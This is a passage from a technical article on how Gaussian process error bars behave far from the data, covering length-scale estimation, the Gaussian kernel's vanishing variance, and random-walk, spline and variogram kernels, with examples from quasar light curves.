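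Kaufman and Shaby (2011), in *The Role of the Range Parameter for Estimation and Prediction in Geostatistics*, warn against reading too much into the theorem, because data can carry a good deal of information about σ_f² without ever determining it completely. If ℓ is small compared with the region, the data contain many nearly independent rises and falls, and σ_f² can be estimated from their spread. Zhang's simulations are consistent with this. When ℓ was 0.1 instead of 0.3, the standard deviation of the estimates of σ_f² was 0.16.

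They also show that the ratio can converge slowly when a user fixes ℓ by hand. In one simulation with ν = 3/2 and 1,600 readings, they set ℓ to twice its true value and fitted only σ_f². The nominal 95% confidence intervals for the ratio contained its true value 17% of the time, compared with 92% when they fitted both parameters.

### Short records and low plateaus

The theorem shows that σ_f² is uncertain, but not whether the usual fit overestimates or underestimates it. Astronomers have studied the direction of the error using quasars, very bright galactic centres whose light varies irregularly. They often model this variation as a damped random walk, which *Optical variability of quasars* (Ivezić and MacLeod, 2013) defines by an exponential covariance. The damped random walk is therefore a GP with a Matérn-1/2 kernel, and its length scale is called the damping timescale.

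*Quasar Selection Based on Photometric Variability* (2010) refits the model to 10,000 simulated brightness records with a damping timescale of 575 days, cut to ten years, three years and one year. For records shorter than the damping timescale, the data constrained only the strength of the short-term fluctuations, which is proportional to the square root of Zhang's ratio. The average fitted timescale and long-run amplitude both fell as the records got shorter, but a growing number of fits gave timescales above 100,000 days.

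*Improving Damped Random Walk parameters for SDSS Stripe 82 Quasars with Pan-STARRS1* (2020) finds that for short records the fitted timescale is about a fifth of the record's length, whatever the true timescale. This bias goes away once the record is several times longer than the true timescale. *Optical Variability of Quasars with 20-Year Photometric Light Curves* (2022) finds a fitted timescale of 20–40% of the record's length.

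A rough calculation shows the effect on a forecast. If the fit gives a length scale of 73 days, a fifth of a one-year record, instead of 575 days, but gets the ratio σ_f²/ℓ right, the fitted σ_f is √(73/575) ≈ 0.36 times its true value. Far from the data, the 95% interval then contains the true value about 52% of the time. The simulated quasar does not drift, so this overconfidence comes entirely from the plateau being too low.

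The same bias probably affects true random walks, since a damped random walk with a very long timescale is almost indistinguishable from one. A record 50 units long would typically yield ℓ ≈ 10 under the one-fifth rule, which is the value in the worked example.

### Readings that do not vary

In the extreme case, the function does not vary at all in the training range, and maximum likelihood can produce a band of zero width. Karvonen and Oates (2022) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* that, for Matérn and similar kernels, the maximum-likelihood length scale is infinite when noise-free readings all differ from the prior mean by the same constant c. In that limit, the prediction is the prior mean plus c and the predictive variance is zero everywhere.

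Two readings are enough, and with a Matérn-1/2 kernel we can follow the effect in the formula for the marginal likelihood. If ρ is the correlation between the two inputs, then

log p(y) = −c² / (σ_f²(1 + ρ)) − ½ log(1 − ρ²) − log(2πσ_f²).

As ℓ grows, ρ approaches one. The first term approaches −c²/(2σ_f²) while the second grows without limit, so past some point a longer length scale always raises the likelihood. In the road example, choosing ℓ to maximize the likelihood of two exact readings of 4 degrees above average, at kilometres 0 and 5, would give a forecast of 4 degrees above average at kilometre 2,000 with no uncertainty.

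Karvonen and Oates mention that such data can arise when Bayesian optimisation happens to sample a flat part of the function, or when someone compares two computer models whose outputs differ by a constant. They prove that three common remedies fail: choosing ℓ by leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting a mean function with unknown coefficients, and fitting σ_f together with ℓ. When the data are only nearly constant, two almost identical data sets can also lead to very different predictions. This sensitivity is what they mean by "ill-posed".

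Assuming some measurement noise makes the predictions stable, but in Karvonen and Oates's numerical experiments the fitted length scale was still infinite when the assumed noise was large enough. The model then treats the function as an unknown constant, and its variance after n readings is σ_f²σ²/(σ² + nσ_f²) at every input. With σ_f = 3 degrees, σ = 1 degree and fifty readings, the 95% interval is ±0.28 degrees at any distance along the road. The alternative is a prior on ℓ that rules out very large values, but Karvonen and Oates object that the prior then largely determines the answer.

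### A guarantee that applies only between the readings

A more favourable result about maximum likelihood is easy to misapply. Karvonen and colleagues consider a fixed function measured without noise at n points in a bounded region. They fit σ_f by maximum likelihood and hold ℓ fixed. As n increases, the true error at a point, divided by the model's standard deviation there, grows no faster than √n, up to logarithmic factors. They call this "slow" overconfidence.

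The guarantee holds even when the kernel has the wrong smoothness, because the fitted σ_f adjusts. If the function is rougher than draws from the GP, σ̂_f grows with n and widens the band. If σ_f were fixed, the ratio of error to standard deviation could grow with n, and faster for larger mismatches in smoothness. The paper's numerical tests, on integrals of six functions, suggest that the √n upper limit is pessimistic. Overconfidence seemed to appear clearly only for the two roughest functions, and it grew more slowly than the limit allows.

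All of this concerns interpolation, where the distance from any prediction to the nearest reading shrinks to zero as readings fill the region. In extrapolation, that distance stays the same however many readings the user adds inside the region.

The same adjustment can do harm outside the region. Karvonen and colleagues prove that if the function is smooth enough to belong to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, σ̂_f is at most the function's norm divided by √n. More readings of the same curve therefore lower the plateau. The narrower band is reasonable between the readings, since the errors there shrink too, but the errors far away do not shrink, so the band can become too narrow there.

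Suppose we observe f(x) = x exactly at evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, and use a Matérn-1/2 kernel with ℓ = 1. The squared norm of f under this kernel is 7/6, so σ̂_f ≈ 1.08/√n. Far from the data, the 95% interval is 0 ± 0.21 with 100 readings and 0 ± 0.021 with 10,000, although the true value at x = 10 is 10. The forecast is still overconfident if we fit ℓ as well. With 100 readings, the likelihood is highest near ℓ = 99 and σ_f² = 0.5, which gives a prediction of 0.91 at x = 10 with a standard deviation of 0.29, an error of more than thirty standard deviations.

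### Whether the function keeps moving away

Many quantities do not drift indefinitely. Ivezić and MacLeod describe a damped random walk as behaving like a random walk over short times but having a finite amplitude over long ones. They report that it describes quasar brightness satisfactorily over periods from 5 to 2,000 days. For such a quantity, a Matérn-1/2 kernel with the right σ_f makes the uncertainty plateau at the correct level.

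For a quantity of this kind, an error bar that keeps growing becomes too wide. We can swap the roles in the worked example, so that the truth is the GP with σ_f = 1 and ℓ = 10 and the model is the random walk with variance 0.2 per unit. At d = 100 the random walk's 95% interval is ±8.77, while the correct one is ±1.96. The random walk's interval almost always contains the truth, but it is about 4.5 times as wide as necessary.

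A plateau can also be too wide. The prongs of a struck tuning fork swing around their resting position by less and less. A stationary kernel fitted to the first second would have a σ_f that matches the large early swings, so its uncertainty band would stay that wide long after the fork had gone quiet.

It is often impossible to tell which case applies from readings inside the training range. *Is Quasar Optical Variability a Damped Random Walk?* (Zu, Kochanek and colleagues, 2012) tested the damped random walk model on records from OGLE, a long-running sky survey. The model agreed well with the data on timescales from about a month to a few years. On longer timescales, the records were consistent with the model but did not constrain the alternatives well.

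Suppose the true function is a damped random walk and we compare it with an undamped one that has the same short-range variance. Damping pulls the function towards its mean at a rate f/ℓ, while random changes add variance 2σ_f²/ℓ per unit of distance. Each unit of distance therefore adds, on average, ½ × (σ_f²/ℓ²) / (2σ_f²/ℓ) = 1/(4ℓ) to the log likelihood advantage of the damped walk. Over a record of length T the average advantage is T/(4ℓ), even if the function is observed continuously and exactly, so measuring more densely cannot raise it.

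With ℓ = 10 and a record 50 units long, the expected difference is 1.25, which means the data are about 3.5 times as probable under the damped walk. That is weak evidence for a choice that changes the interval at d = 100 by a factor of more than four. To expect a factor of 100 in favour of the damped walk, the user would need a record about 18 length scales long.

With shorter records, the decision has to rest on knowledge of the quantity itself. Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, call stationary kernels "poorly suited for extrapolation" in general, but the kernels fail on their examples for different reasons. For stock prices, the standard model they cite is a random walk with drift in the log price, so the forecast variance should grow without limit.

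Their other example is the learning curve of a machine-learning model, which tracks its performance during training. Such curves rise quickly and then level off. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so uncertainty about its final value is bounded. A band of fixed width is reasonable here, provided that the width reflects how much final accuracy differs between training runs. But the band is centred in the wrong place, because a stationary GP fitted to the first few epochs, with their average accuracy as its prior mean, predicts that accuracy will fall back to that average.

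## A different failure: the Gaussian kernel's variance is too small

A plateau that is too low makes intervals too narrow many length scales from the data. The Gaussian kernel's predictive variance can also be almost zero at unmeasured points within a few length scales of the data, which is a separate failure.

Karvonen and Oates base their case against the Gaussian kernel on this failure. It matters in practice because many users keep the default kernel, which is Gaussian in GPy and scikit-learn, two widely used software packages, and in a kernel-building function in BoTorch, a library for Bayesian optimisation.

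### A bound that ignores where the readings are

Take n noise-free readings at any distinct points of an interval [a, b], and a Gaussian kernel with σ_f = 1. Karvonen and Oates prove that at every x in the interval

V(x) ≤ 2 (√2 (b − a)/ℓ)^(2n) / n!

If the signal variance is σ_f² instead of 1, the right-hand side gains a factor of σ_f². The bound does not depend on the positions of the readings, so it holds even if they are all at one end.

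If the interval is one length scale long and n = 10, the bound is 2 × 2¹⁰/10!, or about 0.0006. Suppose an error-free thermometer takes ten readings, all within the first kilometre of the road from the earlier examples (σ_f = 3 degrees, ℓ = 10 km). The 95% interval at kilometre 10 is at most ±0.14 degrees. With a Matérn-3/2 kernel and the same σ_f and ℓ, the interval is at least ±4.6 degrees, no matter how many readings the thermometer takes in the first kilometre.

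The proof compares the GP with polynomial interpolation. √V(x) is the worst error of the posterior mean at x over functions f with norm at most one, and no other weighted sum of the readings has a smaller worst error. The polynomial of degree n − 1 through the readings is such a weighted sum, so its worst error is at least √V(x). Its error at x is the n-th derivative of f at some point of the interval, divided by n! and multiplied by the n distances from x to the readings, each at most b − a. The square of that derivative is at most (2n)!/(2ⁿ n! ℓ²ⁿ), which grows roughly as 2ⁿ n!/ℓ²ⁿ. Squaring the error divides this by (n!)², which leaves a factor of n! in the denominator. Since n! eventually outgrows any fixed number raised to the power 2n, the bound on V(x) goes to zero as n grows.

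On a long interval, n may have to be large before the bound becomes small. If b − a = 3ℓ, the bound stays above the prior variance until n = 47. At n = 60 it is 0.0000005.

### Two inputs, with the data in one corner

Karvonen and Oates illustrate the effect on the square [−2, 2]², with ℓ = 2 and a grid of noise-free readings confined to the corner [1, 2]². For the Matérn kernels with ν = 1/2 and 3/2, the variance rises quickly outside the corner. For the Gaussian kernel, the variance is essentially zero on [0, 1]², even though that square contains no readings. Adding readings in the corner lowers the Gaussian kernel's variance over the whole domain.

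Their bound for d inputs has the same form as before, with m in place of n and an extra factor d, but it requires the readings to include a grid with m points per side. A 10 × 10 grid in the corner therefore guarantees a variance below 0.0012 throughout [0, 2]². This grid takes a hundred readings, whereas one input needed ten.

There are also exceptions with two or more inputs. If all the readings lie on a line, a circle or any other curve defined by a polynomial equation, the variance at each point off the curve stays above a positive constant, no matter how many readings there are. For example, temperatures measured only along a perfectly straight road would leave uncertainty about the temperature in the fields beside it.

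### Analytic functions

The cause is the smoothness of the functions in the prior. Karvonen and Oates give a series expansion of the Gaussian kernel, from which it follows that a function drawn from the GP has the form

f(x) = σ_f exp(−x²/2ℓ²) Σ_p c_p (x/ℓ)^p / √(p!), p = 0, 1, 2, …

where the coefficients c_p are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The power series converges for every x, so f is analytic, which means that near any point it equals its own Taylor series. Exact knowledge of f on a short stretch gives all its derivatives at a point there. The derivatives give every coefficient, and the coefficients give f everywhere. Two such functions that agree on one short stretch therefore agree along the whole line.

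Real quantities seldom behave like this. Suppose a cold valley lowers the temperature only between kilometres 8 and 10. The temperatures over the first kilometre are the same with or without the valley, so at most one of the two temperature curves can be a draw from the GP. The tiny variance would be right if the prior were right. The statistician Michael Stein objected in 1999 that such smoothness is unrealistic for physical processes. Rasmussen and Williams repeat his objection, while noting that the Gaussian kernel is probably the most widely used kernel in their field.

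### How this fits with the plateau

The previous sections showed that V(x) returns to σ_f² far from the data, which seems to contradict a variance that goes to zero everywhere. The series resolves this. Suppose n exact readings crowd together around x = 0. In the limit they determine the first n coefficients and leave the others at their prior variance, so at distance d

V(d)/σ_f² = exp(−d²/ℓ²) Σ_{p ≥ n} (d²/ℓ²)^p / p!

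This is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean d²/ℓ² is at least n. With n = 1 it equals 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²), the formula for a single reading.

| Crowded exact readings | V/σ_f² at d = ℓ | at 2ℓ | at 3ℓ | at 5ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, n = 1 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian, n = 5 | 0.004 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian, n = 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.008 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian, n = 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 0.87 |
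| Matérn-3/2, any n ≥ 2 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a fixed set of readings, the variance climbs to the plateau as d grows, but at any fixed distance it falls to zero as readings accumulate elsewhere. It reaches half the plateau at about d = √n ℓ, which is about ten length scales for a hundred crowded readings. The Matérn-3/2 row repeats the earlier limit for a known value and slope, which two crowded readings already reach.

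### Bumps and the Matérn lower bound

For a Matérn kernel, as reported earlier, V(x) is at least a constant times δ^(2ν), where δ ≤ 1 is the distance from x to the nearest reading. Karvonen and Oates prove this with a bump function, a smooth function that is positive inside a ball and exactly zero outside it, like the cold valley. They centre a bump g of radius δ on x, so g is zero at every reading. Any weighted sum of those readings is therefore zero, and the prediction misses by g(x). Since √V(x) is the worst error over functions of norm one, V(x) is at least g(x)² divided by the squared norm of g. For a Matérn kernel, that squared norm grows no faster than δ^(−2ν) as the bump narrows, which gives the bound. The constant does not depend on the number of readings or on their noise.

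This proof fails for the Gaussian kernel because its function space contains no bumps. Every function in the space is analytic, and an analytic function that is zero on any interval is zero everywhere.

In *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*, Vazquez and Bect (2009) use the term "no-empty-ball property" for this distinction. A kernel has the property if V(x) goes to zero only when readings come arbitrarily close to x, leaving no empty ball around x. They prove that Matérn kernels have the property and the Gaussian kernel lacks it. They wrote that finding an exact condition for it was an open problem.

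*Bumps and polynomials in RKHSs of translation-invariant kernels* (Karvonen, 2021) comes close to such a condition, based on how fast the kernel's spectral density falls as the frequency ω grows. If it falls as exp(−|ω|^β), the function space contains bumps when β < 1 and none when β ≥ 1. The Gaussian kernel has β = 2 and the inverse quadratic kernel has β = 1, so neither kernel's space contains bumps, even though the inverse quadratic kernel's correlation decays slowly. The same is true of spectral mixture kernels whose spectral densities are sums of Gaussians.

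### Noisy readings

Measurement noise slows the failure but does not prevent it in the limit. Karvonen and Oates prove that if the readings fill any region ever more densely, however small, V(x) goes to zero at every x, whatever the noise variance. The proof divides each weight that would predict f(x) from exact readings among many neighbouring noisy readings, so that the noise averages out. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the number of readings needed can be enormous because extrapolation weights are large and alternate in sign, which amplifies the noise.

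A rough calculation with the series indicates the speed. Suppose 100 readings cover a stretch one length scale long, and the noise standard deviation is a third of σ_f, as for the thermometer. These readings usefully determine about three coefficients, and each further coefficient takes about fifty times as many readings. Half a length scale past the end of the stretch, V is roughly a tenth of σ_f² for the Gaussian kernel and at least a quarter of σ_f² for the Matérn-3/2 kernel. This modest gap is consistent with Karvonen and Oates's judgement that the Gaussian kernel is "far less dangerous" with noisy data.

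Computer simulations usually have no noise, and the first problem the kernel causes there is numerical. The condition number of the covariance matrix K, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, is at least σ_f² divided by the variance predicted at the newest reading's location just before that reading was taken. A tiny variance therefore makes K almost impossible to invert. With ℓ = 2 and evenly spaced readings between 0 and 1, eight readings are enough to exhaust double precision.

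Software gets around this by adding a "nugget", a small artificial noise variance. Karvonen and Oates cite defaults of 10⁻⁸ in GPy and 10⁻⁶ in GPyTorch, and they object to changing a model just so that a computer can handle it. A nugget also makes V larger, but not by enough. With the same 100 readings and a noise variance of 10⁻⁶ σ_f², V is still about a thousandth of σ_f² half a length scale past the end of the data.

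### Why fitting the length scale does not cure it

Fitting σ_f cannot help, because it multiplies V(x) by the same number everywhere, inside and outside the sampled region. Fitting ℓ can raise the variance by shortening the length scale, but Karvonen and Oates argue that the rise is uniform. If ℓ shrinks at a rate they derive, roughly 1/√n, their bound on the variance falls as a power of n instead of factorially. The variance of a Matérn kernel also falls at this rate, but only where there are readings, whereas the Gaussian variance falls at least this fast over the whole interval.

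Their argument does not cover every length scale. The variance starts to climb at a distance of about √n ℓ, so if ℓ shrinks faster than 1/√n as n grows, that distance goes to zero and the plateau returns just outside the data. Fitting a visibly rough function may well make ℓ shrink this fast.

The harder case is a function that looks smooth in the sampled region. The marginal likelihood then favours a long length scale, and the variance far outside that region becomes tiny. Readings from the first kilometre contain no information about the valley at kilometre 9, so no method of choosing ℓ from those readings can account for it.

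Fitting the length scale can fail inside the sampled region too. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, study noisy data covering a whole interval and a prior that closely approximates the Gaussian kernel. They fit the length scale by marginal likelihood and take a ball of functions around the posterior mean that holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability. If the true function's frequency components decay steadily as a power of the frequency, the probability that the ball contains it tends to zero as the data improve. This remains true if the ball is widened by any factor that grows more slowly than √(log n).

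A constant widening of the ball is enough for a class of analytic functions. Hadji and Szabó restore coverage for a broad class of other functions by widening the ball in proportion to log n. They also propose correcting the fitted length scale, which is too long.

### An optimiser that stops exploring

Yarotsky (2011), in *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement*, shows that Bayesian optimisation can stop exploring when the error bars away from the data are too narrow. Expected improvement is a rule that chooses the next point where the GP predicts the largest average gain over the best value so far. Yarotsky minimised −exp(−x²) on [−1, 1] with the matching Gaussian kernel, starting at the minimum, x = 0. The next points were −0.63, 0.77, 0.23, −0.1 and 0.0036, and later points were ever closer to zero, with the tenth at about 10⁻⁴³.

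This does no harm for this function, since its minimum is at zero. But if we add a deep, infinitely smooth dip in a gap between the measured points, the rule makes exactly the same choices and never finds the new minimum.

Yarotsky gives reasons not to overgeneralize from the example. It has one input and fixed hyperparameters, practical runs may take too few measurements for the effect to appear, and occasionally measuring a point from a fixed, space-filling list would fix the problem. He also needed 300-digit arithmetic to run the example. He still recommends a rougher kernel, such as a Matérn, for general use.

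### What to use instead

Karvonen and Oates recommend a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or 5/2 as the default when the user has no real prior information. Rasmussen and Williams favour the same two values, because ν = 1/2 gives very rough functions and it is hard to distinguish ν = 7/2 from the Gaussian limit using a finite set of noisy readings. A Matérn kernel can be overconfident too, but Karvonen and Oates consider the problem much less severe, and fitting the hyperparameters often fixes it.

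For a user convinced that the function is infinitely differentiable, they suggest either inverse multiquadrics, the family that includes the inverse quadratic, or what they call Gevrey kernels, whose spectral densities have β < 1. In their example, with four readings in the first half of an interval, both the inverse quadratic and a Gevrey kernel give much wider bands than the Gaussian on the empty half. Gevrey kernels are awkward to use because few have a closed formula.

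All of these alternatives are stationary, so their variance still plateaus far from the data. Karvonen and Oates decline to debate whether a stationary kernel is a reasonable choice, but say in a footnote that it probably is not.

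## Random-walk and spline kernels

The predictive variance V(x) cannot exceed the prior variance k(x, x), so error bars can widen without limit only if the prior variance does too. No stationary kernel meets this condition. The random-walk kernel from the earlier worked example is the simplest one that does.

### Brownian motion

Brownian motion is a random walk with Gaussian changes that starts at f(0) = 0. Write q for its variance per unit of distance, which was 0.2 in the worked example. For inputs 0 ≤ x ≤ x', the value f(x') is f(x) plus an independent change, so the covariance of the two values is just the variance of f(x), which is qx. The kernel is therefore

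k(x, x') = q min(x, x').

Suppose a user has exact readings at x₁ < … < xₙ and wants a prediction at distance d past the last one. The covariance between f(xₙ + d) and f(xᵢ) is qxᵢ, the same as the covariance between f(xₙ) and f(xᵢ). The column k_n(x) is therefore identical to the last column of K, and multiplying it by K⁻¹ gives a weight of one to the last reading and zero to all the others. Hence

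μ = yₙ and V = q(xₙ + d) − qxₙ = qd.

The forecast stays at the last value, and its variance grows in proportion to the distance from the last reading. If the function is a random walk with this q, the intervals have the right coverage at every distance. Between readings, the mean follows the straight lines that join them, as *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2023) points out. At distance a from the reading on the left and b from the reading on the right, the variance is qab/(a + b).

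With noisy readings, the value at the last input is uncertain. If its variance is V_f, the variance at distance d is V_f + qd. For example, with one reading per unit of distance, a noise variance of 1 and q = 0.2, V_f settles at about 0.36. The forecast is then a weighted average of past readings, in which the latest has a weight of 0.36 and each earlier reading has 0.64 times the weight of the one after it.

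### Fractional Brownian motion

Fractional Brownian motion has an extra parameter H between 0 and 1, the Hurst parameter, and the kernel

k(x, x') = (q/2) (|x|^(2H) + |x'|^(2H) − |x − x'|^(2H)).

The variance of a change over distance d is q·d^(2H), and H = 1/2 gives Brownian motion again. For other values of H, neighbouring changes over equal distances have correlation 2^(2H−1) − 1, which is 0.41 for H = 0.75 and −0.29 for H = 0.25. A rise therefore tends to be followed by another rise when H is above one half, and by a fall when H is below it.

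This also changes the forecast. Suppose f(0) = 0 and an exact reading at x = 1 gives f(1) = 1. With Brownian motion, the forecast is 1 everywhere beyond x = 1. With H = 0.75, it is 2.9 ten units later and 5.8 fifty units later, whereas a straight line through the two points would reach 11 and 51. With H = 0.25, the forecast falls back towards 0.5, midway between the two known values.

Bolin, Braunsteins and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Whittle-Matérn Fields and Sparse Spatial Extremes*, prove that, for a fixed set of readings, the variance of the prediction far from the data grows as d^(2H), just as it would with a single reading. They also prove that the difference between the prediction and a weighted average of the readings changes as d^(2H−1), so it grows for H > 1/2, stays constant for H = 1/2 and shrinks to zero for H < 1/2.

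### Integrated Brownian motion and cubic splines

For many quantities, a function that jitters like a random walk is too rough. Integrating Brownian motion gives a function whose slope, instead of its value, follows a random walk. With q now the variance that the slope gains per unit of distance, the kernel for x ≤ x' is

k(x, x') = (q/2) x² (x' − x/3).

Users normally add an intercept and a slope with very wide priors, so that the function need not start flat at zero. *Comparison of Bayesian Nonparametric Density Estimation Methods* (2020) uses exactly this model, which it credits to Grace Wahba's work on splines. The link is that the posterior mean is a cubic smoothing spline, a curve made of cubic pieces that balances closeness to the data against the integral of its squared second derivative. *Regression with I-priors* (2017) describes the cubic spline smoother in the same way. (An infinitely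 wide neural network can produce this kernel too, as the next section explains.)

Past the last reading, the function is its last value, plus d times its last slope, plus the effect of new random changes in the slope. A change that occurs at distance s past the last reading has d − s units in which to act, so the new changes contribute a variance of q∫(d − s)² ds = qd³/3. Therefore

V = V_f + 2dC + d²V_slope + qd³/3,

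where V_f and V_slope are the variances of the value and slope at the last reading, and C is their covariance. The mean continues in a straight line with the last estimated slope.

Which of the four terms is largest depends on the distance. Suppose the road from the earlier examples has a thermometer reading every kilometre, with a noise standard deviation of 1 degree, and q = 0.0001 degrees² per km³. After many readings, V_f is about 0.14, C about 0.01 and V_slope about 0.0014. Thirty kilometres past the last reading, the uncertain slope contributes 1.3 degrees² to the variance and new changes in the slope contribute 0.9. At a hundred kilometres they contribute 14 and 33, and the total variance is about 50, which gives a 95% interval of ±14 degrees.

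The table compares how the variance grows when the last value is known exactly. For integrated Brownian motion, the slope is also known exactly. The four models whose variance keeps growing have the same variance at d = 1.

| Model | V at d = 1 | V at d = 10 | V at d = 50 | 95% half-width at d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn-1/2, σ_f = 1, ℓ = 10 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Fractional Brownian, H = 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
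| Brownian | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 6.2 |
| Fractional Brownian, H = 0.75 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 71 | 16 |
| Integrated Brownian | 0.2 | 200 | 25,000 | 310 |

At d = 50, the widest interval is more than a hundred times as wide as the narrowest one that grows. Replacing a stationary kernel with one of these models removes the plateau, but the user still has to choose the right rate of growth. An interval of ±310 may be as useless as one that is too narrow if the quantity typically changes by less than half a unit over the first unit of distance.

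### Variograms and intrinsic kernels

The Brownian kernel fixes f(0) = 0, which has the same effect as an exact reading of zero at x = 0. If the first thermometer stands at kilometre 30, the error bar shrinks to zero at kilometre 0, although nobody has measured anything there. Counting kilometres from a different town would move this false certainty to that town.

The remedy is to model only the differences between values. The variogram v gives the variance of the difference between the function's values at two inputs. Mohammadi (2026), in *Kriging and Gaussian processes*, calls a random function intrinsically stationary if this difference has mean zero and a variance that depends only on the separation of the inputs. The variance of the function itself need not exist. Half the variogram is called the semivariogram, but some authors call it the variogram, so formulas from different papers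 can differ by a factor of two.

The variogram v(d) is qd for Brownian motion and q·d^(2H) for fractional Brownian motion. For a stationary kernel with correlation ρ(d), it is 2σ_f²(1 − ρ(d)), which levels off at 2σ_f² if the correlation falls to zero. Removing the origin therefore makes error bars grow without limit only if the variogram is also unbounded.

Predictions need nothing more than the variogram. Take any weighted sum Σᵢ aᵢf(xᵢ) whose weights add up to zero. Adding a constant to the function leaves this sum unchanged, and its variance is

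−½ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ v(xᵢ − xⱼ).

Since a variance cannot be negative, the double sum must never be positive for such weights. Mohammadi gives this as the condition for a valid variogram. It is weaker than the condition for a kernel, which must hold for all weights.

Ordinary kriging, the standard geostatistical method for an unknown constant mean, predicts f(x) by a weighted sum of the readings, with weights λᵢ that add up to one. The coefficients in the error f(x) − Σᵢ λᵢf(xᵢ) therefore add up to zero, so the variogram determines the error's variance. Kriging uses the λᵢ that minimise this variance. With a single exact reading, the weight must be one and the variance is v(d). For Brownian motion this is qd on both sides of the reading, and kilometre 0 is not a special point.

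An intrinsic kernel can still go into ordinary GP software. Setting the function to zero at one input, say x = 0, turns the variogram into the kernel ½(v(x) + v(x') − v(x − x')), which is how the fractional Brownian formula arises. Adding a constant with a very large prior variance then removes the effect of the fixed value, so the predictions are the same whichever input is chosen.

### Why a variogram cannot grow as the cube of distance

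The change in a function over a distance 2d is the sum of two changes over distance d, each with variance v(d). The variance of this sum is at most 4v(d), which it reaches only if the two changes are perfectly correlated. Doubling the distance can therefore multiply a variogram by at most four, whereas cubic growth would multiply it by eight.

If the correlation is perfect at every distance, the function is a straight line with a random slope, and its variogram is proportional to d². Any other continuous variogram must grow more slowly than d², so H must be less than one.

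The limit does not apply to integrated Brownian motion because its differences are not stationary. If the slope is zero at x = 0, the variance of f(x + d) − f(x) is q(xd² + d³/3), which depends on x because the slope's variance grows with x. But its second differences are stationary, so the variance of f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h) is 2qh³/3 at every x.

Higher-order intrinsic models build on this fact by specifying the variance only for weighted sums that cancel every straight line, that is, sums where Σᵢ aᵢ and Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ are both zero. For integrated Brownian motion, q|d|³/12 replaces −½v(d) in the variance formula, so the variance can grow cubically with distance. These models need at least two readings before any prediction has a finite variance. With two exact readings a distance h apart, the forecast is the line through them, and its variance at a distance d beyond the nearer reading is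 qd²(d + h)/3.

### Long length scales and the flat limit

In the earlier table of Matérn-1/2 fits to a random walk, coverage far from the data improved as ℓ grew. One could therefore object that a stationary kernel with a very long length scale is enough.

The variogram of the Matérn-1/2 kernel is 2σ_f²(1 − exp(−d/ℓ)). If ℓ and σ_f² grow together so that q = 2σ_f²/ℓ stays fixed, the variogram tends to qd at every fixed distance d, and the process becomes Brownian motion with an unknown starting level. This limit depends on σ_f² and ℓ only through their ratio, which dense data can determine under Zhang's 2004 theorem, and not on their separate values, which such data leave uncertain.

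Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit*. They hold the data fixed, let the length scale ℓ go to infinity so that the kernel becomes flat over the range of the data, and raise σ_f² as a power of ℓ. The predictive mean and variance both converge. If σ_f² rises as ℓ^(2ν), regression with the Matérn kernels for ν = 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2 becomes spline smoothing with free polynomial trends. Zhang, Stringer and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based Smoothing with Integrated Wiener Processes and Overlapping Splines*, give the variance growth for the corresponding priors, in which Brownian motion (also called a Wiener process) is integrated zero, one or more times.

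| Stationary kernel | Ratio held fixed | Limit | Variance at distance d, given the value and derivatives at the last point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn-1/2 | σ_f²/ℓ | Brownian motion | qd | constant |
| Matérn-3/2 | σ_f²/ℓ³ | integrated Brownian motion | qd³/3 | straight line |
| Matérn-5/2 | σ_f²/ℓ⁵ | Brownian motion integrated twice | qd⁵/20 | parabola |
| Gaussian | – | polynomial regression | – | polynomial |

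As the length scale ℓ grows, the fit from a Gaussian kernel tends to a polynomial rather than a spline, and the polynomial's degree depends on how fast the signal variance σ_f² rises with ℓ. The fit from a Matérn kernel also tends to a polynomial if σ_f² rises too slowly, and it passes through every data point regardless of the noise if σ_f² rises too fast.

The objection therefore holds at distances well below ℓ. At distance d past an exact reading, the ratio of the Matérn-1/2 variance to the Brownian variance qd is (1 − exp(−2d/ℓ))/(2d/ℓ). At d = ℓ/10 this ratio is 0.91, so the interval is about 5% too narrow for a random walk. At d = ℓ it is 0.43, and the interval is about a third too narrow. To forecast a random walk to a distance D, a user could set ℓ = 10D, fit σ_f, and get nearly the right answer.

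That user would have to fix ℓ by hand, because maximum likelihood tends to give a much shorter length scale, as it did in the quasar simulations. A smoother kernel with a very long length scale also causes numerical problems. The largest eigenvalue of K grows as ℓ^(2ν) while the smallest stays the same, so for a Matérn-3/2 kernel each doubling of ℓ multiplies the condition number by about eight.

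The usual nugget does not help. Barthelmé and colleagues show that it keeps the fitting procedure from finding solutions with long length scales. For a Matérn-3/2 kernel with readings one unit apart and ℓ = 1,000, σ_f² is about 48 million times q. A nugget of 10⁻⁶σ_f² then adds artificial noise with a variance of about 48q, while random changes in slope between one reading and the next contribute a variance of only q/3.

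A very long length scale can be the best choice. Barthelmé and colleagues generated noisy data from the function x + 0.1 sin(2πx) and chose the hyperparameters of a Matérn-5/2 kernel by leave-one-out cross-validation. With enough noise, the only optimum was at a very long length scale, and it fitted only the linear trend. At moderate noise levels, a second optimum appeared that also followed the sine wave, and at low noise only the second remained.

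They recommend using spline models directly for functions of up to three inputs, since this removes the length scale. Their argument mostly concerns the fit within the data, but splines also suit extrapolation because their error bars keep growing with distance from the data. This is a drawback if the quantity is bounded.

### Models that span both cases

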